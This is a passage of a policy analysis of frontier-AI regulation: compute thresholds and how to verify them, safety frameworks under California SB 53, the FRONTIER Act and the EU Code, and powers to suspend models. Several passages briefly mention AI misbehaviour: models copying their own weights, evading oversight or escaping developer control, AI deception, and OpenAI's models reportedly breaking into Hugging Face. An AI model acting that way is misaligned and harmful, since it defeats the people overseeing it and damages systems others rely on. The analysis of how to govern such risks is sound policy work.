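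Larger errors come from using the wrong inputs. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses a quarter of them at a time takes about as much compute to train, per token, as the 400-billion-parameter model above. Putting the full 1.6 trillion into the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of four. With the hardware method, the usual error is using the top speed for the wrong numerical precision. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so choosing the wrong figure from the data sheet doubles or halves the estimate. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

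Erben and colleagues prefer that regulators use the hardware method, because it is simple, works for any kind of training and reveals less about a developer's techniques. However, it counts everything the chips did, including work that the law may exclude. The parameter method can separate one training stage from another, but it requires the regulator to know the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard closely.

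One proposal would require developers to report both estimates of training compute and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Estimates of 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ would give about 4.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission is less strict and lets a provider use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions.

### What counts towards the total

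Suppose the developer spends another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶, just above the American threshold. If the law counted only pre-training, the same model would reach about a third of the threshold and its developer would have no duties under SB 53.

The later stages have grown quickly, according to estimates from Erben and colleagues. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, they estimate that about 20% of the compute was spent after pre-training. In the invented model, that share is 66%. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning explicitly.

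Even then, it is unclear which compute "counting reinforcement learning" includes. Generating an attempt takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from each attempt once, generating attempts uses a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. Excluding it lowers the total to 8.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold again.

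The proportions can be far more uneven. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

In such cases, Erben and colleagues would count computation that either directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The computation that generated AlphaGo Zero's moves counts under the second criterion, because the moves came from the program's own play at that moment and would have been worth much less for training a different program.

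The Commission starts from the broader principle that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It exempts safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of helper models, such as the graders used in reinforcement learning.

The two approaches differ on synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data. The Commission counts that compute unless the data is publicly accessible. It also includes discarded material, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission's reading seems closer to the law, since a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) names synthetic data generation among the activities to include, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

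They also differ on combined models. Suppose a developer builds one large model out of ten smaller ones, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would add them up and get 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would normally use the largest single figure, 10²⁵, on the grounds that putting ten models together does not make the result ten times as capable. That is probably right about capability, but it makes the total harder to interpret, because it is no longer a count of the work that went into the model. (A company that modifies another company's model has a separate test in the EU, based on one-third of the original compute.)

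Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They argue that small errors hardly matter because thresholds go up by factors of ten. That holds for most models, but not for one near a threshold. In the example, generating the attempts accounts for about 17% of the compute, and the model exceeds 10²⁶ only if that share is counted. The Commission's 30% margin causes the same difficulty, since a reported 1.06 × 10²⁶ could mean anything from about 0.74 × 10²⁶ to 1.38 × 10²⁶. A developer that close to a threshold would be wise to assume that the law applies.

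### Where the threshold should be

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they advised the EU to raise its upper threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that the lower figure would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk, using up the time of a regulator with limited staff.

The number of models that the 10²⁵ threshold would cover was very uncertain. Erben and colleagues forecast it for three dates up to August 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind notable models. Their estimates ranged from 25 models to 2,007. An office with enough staff to examine 25 models properly could do little more than process the paperwork for 2,000.

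Their advice depends on what the threshold is for. If a regulator wants early warning of new abilities, it should watch the largest training runs and raise the threshold as those runs grow. If it wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Erben and colleagues raise this as an open question, though their recommendation clearly favours the first aim. They would rely on the Commission to designate smaller dangerous models.

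That seems a reasonable division of labour, but it relies heavily on designation. A compute threshold applies automatically and the provider has to come forward, whereas designation requires somebody to notice the model and the Commission to make a case that its capabilities or impact match the frontier's. A model as dangerous as the best models of two years ago might not meet that standard, however much harm it could do. Raising the threshold makes more sense if society has adapted to the older models by then, for example by fixing the software flaws they can find. Erben and colleagues expect some such adaptation, but nobody can guarantee it.

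They also say that compute thresholds would become useless if developers could make their existing models much more capable with little extra training compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. In one of their examples, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to adjust its Tülu 405B model to human preferences, about one part in 80,000 of the compute already used to train it. The model's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but the extra compute was too small for any plausible compute threshold to detect.

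A threshold in dollars would be easier for the public to understand. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at about $7 million. But the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 every year, and it is unclear whether the cost should include salaries and failed experiments. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by using a company's total AI spending over three years instead of the cost of each model. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are sensitive to the wording of the questions, and a developer gets them only after training.

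A developer determined to stay below any published threshold may well find a way, which is another reason to keep a power to designate individual models.

### When a developer must notify the regulator

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model reaches the threshold, because they reserve chips and plan their runs well ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The developer of the invented model would know from its plans that the model would reach 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could not wait to notify until day 18, when the running total passes 10²⁵.

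A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model. If it planned to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decided to add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the two-week notification period would start when it knew the extra training would take the model over the threshold.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the date the model met the test, even if the Commission found out later.

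Erben and colleagues examined when a developer can fairly be said to know. Three to twelve months before training, it has a rough design and an idea of how many chips it can get. Two to six weeks before, it runs small experiments to predict how the full model will behave. Shortly before the start, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips. They recommend notification at that last point, because the estimate is reliable by then and the developer has not yet spent most of the money. They give inconsistent figures for how long before training this would be, ranging from a few days to four weeks.

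A regulator learns from such an early notice that a model is coming, but little about how dangerous it will be. Erben and colleagues would therefore require a second report when training finishes and a third when the model is final. The first notice is still useful because a training run typically lasts two to six months, so a regulator that needs four weeks to prepare its tests and find experts can do that while the model is training.

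It is harder to decide when the duty should begin if developers update one model continuously instead of training models in separate runs, because there is then no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty could begin when a developer commits to a training programme that will cross the threshold within a set period.

### Checking the figures

All these compute thresholds depend on numbers that developers supply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the UK and the United States and found that none had an independent technical means of confirming those numbers.

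The easiest check is to compare the two estimates. They normally agree to within a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. A regulator could make a third estimate from electricity use, which EU providers already have to document. If each chip in the invented cluster draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster uses about 540,000 kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. An electricity meter would make that difference obvious. But a meter reading doesn't show whether a cluster is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

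These comparisons mostly rely on the developer's own documents, so a consistent set of false figures would pass. Records from a cloud provider are better evidence. The provider already logs how many chips each customer rented, for how long and how they were connected, because it needs this information for billing. A customer that rented 16,000 linked chips for 65 days could have done at most about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, assuming 60% utilisation. A declared figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ would therefore be believable, but 10²⁶ would be too high.

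The records give an upper limit but do not show how much of the work was training. Software can help by recognising the pattern that training leaves in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to hide what they are doing.

The legal obstacles are bigger than the technical ones. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand a cloud provider's records, and about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe. Some developers also own their data centres, so the records come from the company being checked. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme, in which a developer asks its cloud provider to confirm the figures.

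If a developer does not declare a training run, the regulator does not know whom to ask about it. One approach is to require cloud providers to check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, applied a version of this requirement to foreign customers of American providers.

Another approach is to keep a register of large computing clusters, using company announcements and chip sales, with satellite images as a last resort. The same order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. That threshold was too high to cover every relevant run. The invented cluster has a top speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, about a sixth of the threshold, yet it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in six months. A lower threshold would cover it, but would also require registering many more data centres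 that never train a frontier model.

A regulator can also check a developer's declared compute against the model's performance. Developers know roughly how performance improves with compute, so a model that does far better than expected for its declared compute deserves a closer look. The explanation may just be good data or a clever method.

Whistleblowers can reveal false or missing figures. Thousands of chips running for two months are difficult to hide from the engineers who maintain them, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Whistleblowing may be the most useful check available now for the handful of companies known to be at the frontier, but it is much weaker against a secretive developer with a few loyal staff.

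In the longer run, chips themselves could measure how much computation a training run uses. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are not secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, so it would become common in the 2030s.

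### Compute spent after training

Another objection is that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Both use compute when the model runs, which training thresholds don't count. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10²⁴ in a model that works on each answer for longer. The second model would be far below the EU's upper threshold.

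Adding this compute to the training total would not solve the problem, because it is too small by comparison. The invented model uses about two FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it instead makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much. That could noticeably improve the answer, but it is less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train the model.

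Adding up the compute for all users would give the wrong figure, because the total would mainly show how popular the model was. At ten million such answers a day, the model would use as much compute in two weeks as in its entire training. A chatbot that helps millions of people with their homework would look more dangerous than a hacking tool with ten customers.

Erben and colleagues reply that techniques of this kind belong to whoever uses the model, so a threshold for developers can ignore them unless the developer uses them during training. This is only partly convincing, because developers now sell models that reason at length by default, and they often decide how much computation an answer gets.

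Some thresholds can also capture models that rely on this compute. The Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, however it achieves them. A test of cyber capabilities can include long reasoning and repeated attempts, and a count of users does not depend on compute. The objection that thresholds miss this compute is strongest against SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which do not cover a model below 10²⁶ FLOP no matter how well it performs with more time to think. Training compute still matters. Erben and colleagues found that a model seems to need a good deal of pre-training before later techniques can add much.

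Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add controls on how models run. By Ansari's count, the technology needed for 15 of 20 possible controls is already in commercial use. None of the controls would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. Controls operated by a cloud provider also become much less effective once people run open-weight models on their own machines.

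A more modest change would be to test models under realistic conditions. An evaluator who gives a model one quick attempt at each task may conclude that it is harmless, even though a customer who pays for a thousand times as much computation could get it to break into a bank's computer systems.

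## Deciding what developers must do during training and before release

Laws usually require the developers they cover to have a written safety plan, called a safety framework. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice all rely on one. They differ in how much the plan must contain and in who, if anyone, judges whether it is good enough.

### What a safety framework contains

SB 53, through California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten listed topics. The FRONTIER Act has a similar list. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code, is far longer and explains how to do much of the work.

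All three start with risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous. A biology threshold, for example, might be that the model lets a beginner get as far as a trained graduate in growing a dangerous virus. Developers choose their own thresholds under all three, but the Code requires that its "risk tiers" be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

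Developers then test whether a model has reached a threshold. SB 53 lets them choose the method. The Code requires quick tests at set points in a model's lifecycle, for example after a certain amount of training compute, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the EU market. Methods include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some testing has to be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions will not reveal an ability nobody expected.

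The test results should then determine the safeguards. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor what customers ask for, or give access only to people it has vetted. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it applies such measures. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list them separately, although its definition of a framework includes reducing catastrophic risks. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning the model.

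Both American measures require the framework to cover the security of unreleased or non-public weights, and SB 53 explicitly includes theft by insiders as well as outsiders. Neither specifies how strong the protection must be. The Code requires each company to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it is defending against. These must include insiders and outside groups with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A company must plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could do much more, only if it expects one to attack. The Code counts an AI model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat. It exempts any model less capable than one already available to download, since stealing it would add little danger.

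SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its models. The developer must explain how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The section does not define "extensively". The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same reporting duty, but a federal official would have to approve a different schedule.

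Europe's rules are less clear about internal use. A company that signs the Code promises to develop or use a model, including internally, only if the risks are acceptable. But the AI Act's duties apply only if the company places the model on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this to include using a model for internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect people's rights. A model used only to help train its successor may fall outside that definition. If the company later sells the model, the full assessment may come months after its staff began using it.

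Finally, someone has to be responsible for this work. SB 53 requires "internal governance practices" but does not require a named official. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would examine whether the company had appointed senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the risks, the executives who run research and products manage them, and another executive, who is not allowed to run either, monitors the work. An internal auditor reports to the board on whether the system is adequate. The separation matters because a head of research whose model is late has a strong reason to accept a doubtful test result.

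### Publishing a plan, following it and having an adequate one

A law can require a developer to publish its plan, to follow the plan, or to have an adequate plan. Suppose a developer's plan promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons but lets the head of research choose the safeguards. The developer meets a duty to publish by posting the plan on its website. It meets a duty to follow the plan by running the tests, even if the results are alarming and the head of research decides that a warning label is enough. Only a duty to have an adequate plan would make that decision unlawful.

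SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It also bans materially false statements about compliance, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. But the law provides no outside test of whether the framework is good enough, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge this limit. They state that the law aims for transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

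A duty to follow one's own plan also gives developers a reason to write vague plans, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

A plan can meet the minimum content requirements and still be inadequate. In November 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a template framework drawn mainly from the Code and partly from SB 53. A company could fill in the blanks, but METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

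The FRONTIER Act would require all large developers to follow their frameworks and undergo a yearly audit. Only the very large ones would also have a licensed independent verification organisation judge whether their frameworks are adequate. King defends this split by comparing it to marking essays, where a professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument. The comparison is fair for specific promises, but an auditor cannot check compliance with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards without also judging their quality.

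The bill does less to ensure adequate safeguards than it first appears to. It lists fines for a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports, but none for having inadequate safeguards. A developer that receives a bad assessment has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Much would depend on regulations that officials have yet to write, which would set out when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the danger is imminent, the government could order the developer to stop.

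EU law requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" that risk adequately or face fines. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which is not listed, has the same legal duty for any model with systemic risk that it places on the market, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

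| Measure | Publish a plan | Follow the plan | Have an adequate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act (in force), for companies that signed the Code | Full plan goes to the Commission's AI Office | Yes | Yes, risks must be acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act (pending), large developers | Yes | Yes | Minimum requirements only |
| FRONTIER Act (pending), very large developers | Yes | Yes | A licensed verifier judges; no fine listed for inadequate safeguards |
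| Senate duty of care (under negotiation in September 2026) | Not known | Not known | Reasonable precautions |

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans, and registered outside evaluators would regularly review the companies and their models.

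### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each.

Take an invented model with $20 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

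so the model passes with $10 billion to spare. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is

0.03 × $1 trillion = $30 billion,

and the model fails by the same amount. The result changes at 2%.

Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to say whether it is above or below 2%. Suppose developers had released 30 equally risky models without a catastrophe. That would happen about 74% of the time if each release had a 1% chance of disaster, and about 40% of the time if the chance were 3%, so the record would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Real models differ too much from one another to provide even that evidence. Evaluators have to rely on tests, expert judgement and arguments about how an accident might happen. Their job may also be getting harder. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports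 mandatory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

The benefits are uncertain too, and the developer, which knows the most about them, has an incentive to estimate them optimistically. The bill does not say whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models don't provide. If only the additional benefits count and a rival's model already provides $15 billion of the $20 billion, the new model adds $5 billion and fails even at 1%.

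The test has two other problems that better measurement would not fix. First, it allows more danger from more useful models. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits could have almost a 20% chance of causing the trillion-dollar loss and still pass. Second, the test only compares total expected benefits with total expected losses, so it can leave out worthwhile precautions. If the developer of the 1% model could spend $100 million to halve the risk, that would prevent $5 billion of expected loss, but the test would not require it because the model already passes.

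Still, some balancing is hard to avoid, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might block every frontier model. A verifier could make the test more cautious by using the top of the plausible range. If experts put the risk between 1% and 3%, the developer would have to add safeguards until even the highest estimate was below 2%. The bill's requirement that safeguards "ensure" the result might support this reading, but the text includes no explicit margin.

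### Acceptable risk and reasonable care

The Code requires signatories to include a margin when deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities and safeguards that fail. For the invented model, a margin that treated an estimated 1% risk as 3% would change the result from a pass to a fail. The Code lets developers choose the size of the margin, as long as it is "appropriate".

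The Code also lets developers estimate risk in words, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. This avoids false precision, but a developer could honestly use the same words for a 1% risk and a 3% risk. The written justification that developers send to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, offers better protection. In it, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that conclusion wrong. For example, a company might write that its model is safe because outsiders cannot remove its refusal training. If somebody then removes it, the company has to revisit the justification and update its report.

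That gives a regulator something definite to check, but each developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions, each with respectable reasons. The EU will have a common standard only when the Commission starts rejecting some of those reasons.

In September 2026 senators were negotiating a third standard. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that the proposal would create a "duty of care", requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, but Reuters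 could not establish what precautions would count as reasonable.

Reasonable care could mean Shavell's ideal, in which a company takes every precaution that is worth its cost. That standard would require the $100 million precaution that the FRONTIER Act's test lets the developer skip. But reasonable care can also be weaker than the Act's test. If a model's risk is 3% and no affordable precaution would reduce it, the developer may have taken reasonable care even though the model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. The duty would stop that model only if holding it back counted as a reasonable precaution. A law could combine the two standards by requiring developers to take every worthwhile precaution and requiring the remaining risk to be acceptable.

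Officials could instead compare a company with its competitors, which is an easier test to apply. But the whole industry may be careless, and with only a handful of frontier developers, each could defend a weak safeguard by pointing to the others. The Code is meant to avoid this by requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

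A company knows exactly how to obey a detailed rule such as "two people must approve every copy of the weights," and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon, while a dispute about a principle such as "protect the weights adequately" could last for years.

King argues against writing today's technical standards into a statute, because the numbers would soon be wrong and some of the standards would stop applying. Controls on the model itself might miss dangers that arise when customers adapt it or connect it to other software. A developer can also train its model to pass a fixed test.

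The case for firmer rules is that principles leave too much to the companies. In September 2026 a coalition including ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders calling for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Officials applying a broad principle must also be able to recognise a bad argument. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to pay technical staff much more than the public sector usually does. Without that expertise, officials may have to accept whatever the developer says is adequate.

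Some proposals would require a specific result but leave the choice of technology to companies. Crowell & Moring describe a planned AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting their systems down. An inspector could ask for a demonstration, and the rule would probably still work for several generations of models. A demonstration would not show whether the company would notice in time that it needed to shut a system down.

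The Code combines the two approaches on security. It lists specific measures but lets a company replace them with others that achieve the same objective, as long as it justifies the change. This seems the best model for long-established fields where experts already know what works, such as protecting computer files from theft. Detecting deception by an AI model is a newer field, and a detailed rule would probably require a method that researchers abandon within a year or two. The law should instead state the required result and make the developer defend its method. Either approach needs regular updating.

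### Whether frameworks have changed what companies do

Frameworks have affected some releases. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards that its framework reserved for models able to give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was that capable, but it could no longer rule it out, and the framework already specified what to do in case of doubt. Anthropic might have taken the same precautions without a framework, so the case is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that frameworks change what developers do.

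Companies have also fallen short of their commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they carried out their safety commitments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, describing it as experimental, but published the model's safety information only weeks later. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model.

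The EU's Code should have had a larger effect, because it demanded more than companies were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it. But signatures show only what companies promised, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties for only a few months.

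OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after SB 53 had taken effect, so a legal duty to publish and follow a framework did not prevent the incident. The break-in alone does not show whether OpenAI departed from its framework or followed one that overlooked the danger. This matters to legislators because stricter enforcement would help in the first case, while a requirement that frameworks be adequate would help in the second.

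The coalition that wrote to the Senate says neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own safety commitments. This is a claim by campaigners, not a measurement, but the known cases fit it. Because Google's document was supposed to be public, outsiders could see that it was late. It would have been much harder for them to find out that a company had skipped an internal test or ignored its result. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to describe every material departure from a company's framework and the company's reasons for it, and would require the company to publish the report with any necessary redactions.

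## Deciding when a government may delay or stop a model

A developer can fully follow its safety framework and still produce a model that officials think nobody should use. Officials' options for responding vary widely. The mildest US measure only lets the government ask to see a model early, while the strictest bill would ban anyone from building certain models.

| Power | Status | Who decides | Finding needed | How long | Appeal |
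|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, operating | The developer, formally | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release | None published |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | 45 days at first | The government must persuade the judge before the model stops |
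| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Pending | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing, then two federal courts |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | That a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| Licensing | Proposal | A licensing agency | That the developer has shown the model to be safe enough | Until the agency grants a licence | Depends on the statute |
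| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending | Congress | None for any particular model | Pause until a new agency exists; no end date for the ban | Only a challenge to the statute itself |

### Voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give a group led by the National Security Agency access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create penalties or a licensing system unless a statute already authorizes them. On paper, a developer can refuse the review or release its model on day 31.

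The 30-day limit is loosely defined. De Mooy says the two-week staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy would set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a specific legal power and gave its reasons. That default matters a good deal if the reviewers are short of staff, because a slow review would not keep the model off the market the way a slow licensing agency would.

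### The June 2026 suspension

Within ten days of the order, the government showed that it had stronger tools. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had argued in a new essay that the order should go further by making testing mandatory for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research.

Two days later the Commerce Department issued its order barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department relied on export controls, which let the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The restrictions therefore lasted 18 days, and the outage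 lasted 19.

Hospitals, universities and banks that had built services on the models lost access to them without warning. De Mooy notes that they had no published criteria to consult and no defined path to reinstatement. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Without a published explanation, outsiders could not rule out that the June order was retaliation, though the earlier ban does not prove that it was.

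### Whether the voluntary scheme amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. The argument is that a developer needs the government's permission in practice if it believes that skipping the review will bring an export-control order, regardless of the executive order's wording. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 within weeks of Anthropic's shutdown, and De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. De Mooy also reports that about 100 organisations have early access to models under the scheme, with no published rules on who qualifies.

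The evidence is still limited. It comes mostly from two companies in one summer, and the export-control order rested on older powers that don't depend on the scheme. OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help in testing a model that was good at hacking. A clearer test would be how the government responded to a developer that declined the review and released a comparable model.

The largest developers have to behave much as if they needed a licence, but if refused, they can't read the criteria, demand reasons or appeal, as a company refused an ordinary licence usually can. The scheme also serves the public badly, because a developer willing to risk the government's anger can release its model anyway.

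### Asking a court first

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to go through a court to delay or stop a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating it. The text was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks where some penalties and time limits should be (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

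Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The judge could suspend use of the model, including inside the company, for an initial 45 days.

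Critics said the draft would make dangerous models too hard to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it might even make stopping them harder than it is now, because it bars every other department and official from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft would not affect export controls and other national security powers. His reply is hard to reconcile with a clause barring every other official, and judges would follow the text.

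Cimino also compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this comparison understates the danger, since a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to stop the model first and argue afterwards. But he also notes that in a workplace emergency a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so going to court need not be slow. Much depends on whether a final bill lets a judge act that quickly and how much proof it requires.

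The size of the required harm may be a bigger obstacle than the judge. Mowshowitz says the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the threshold. The draft's threshold applies to the risk of harm rather than damage already done, so Commerce could have argued that the same models might do far worse. But it would have had to prove that such harm was imminent, and Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused harm on that scale.

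Courts may decide a similar question even without a new law. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

### A FRONTIER Act order from start to finish

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without going to court first. Suppose a very large developer has trained a model that its engineers already use to write code. The developer's independent verification organisation finds that the model can break into the control systems of power grids and that the company's monitoring would probably miss an attempt. The bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office implies the following sequence.

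1. On day 0, the verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.
2. On day 4, after a preliminary determination, the secretary issues a provisional order suspending the model's internal use. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too close.
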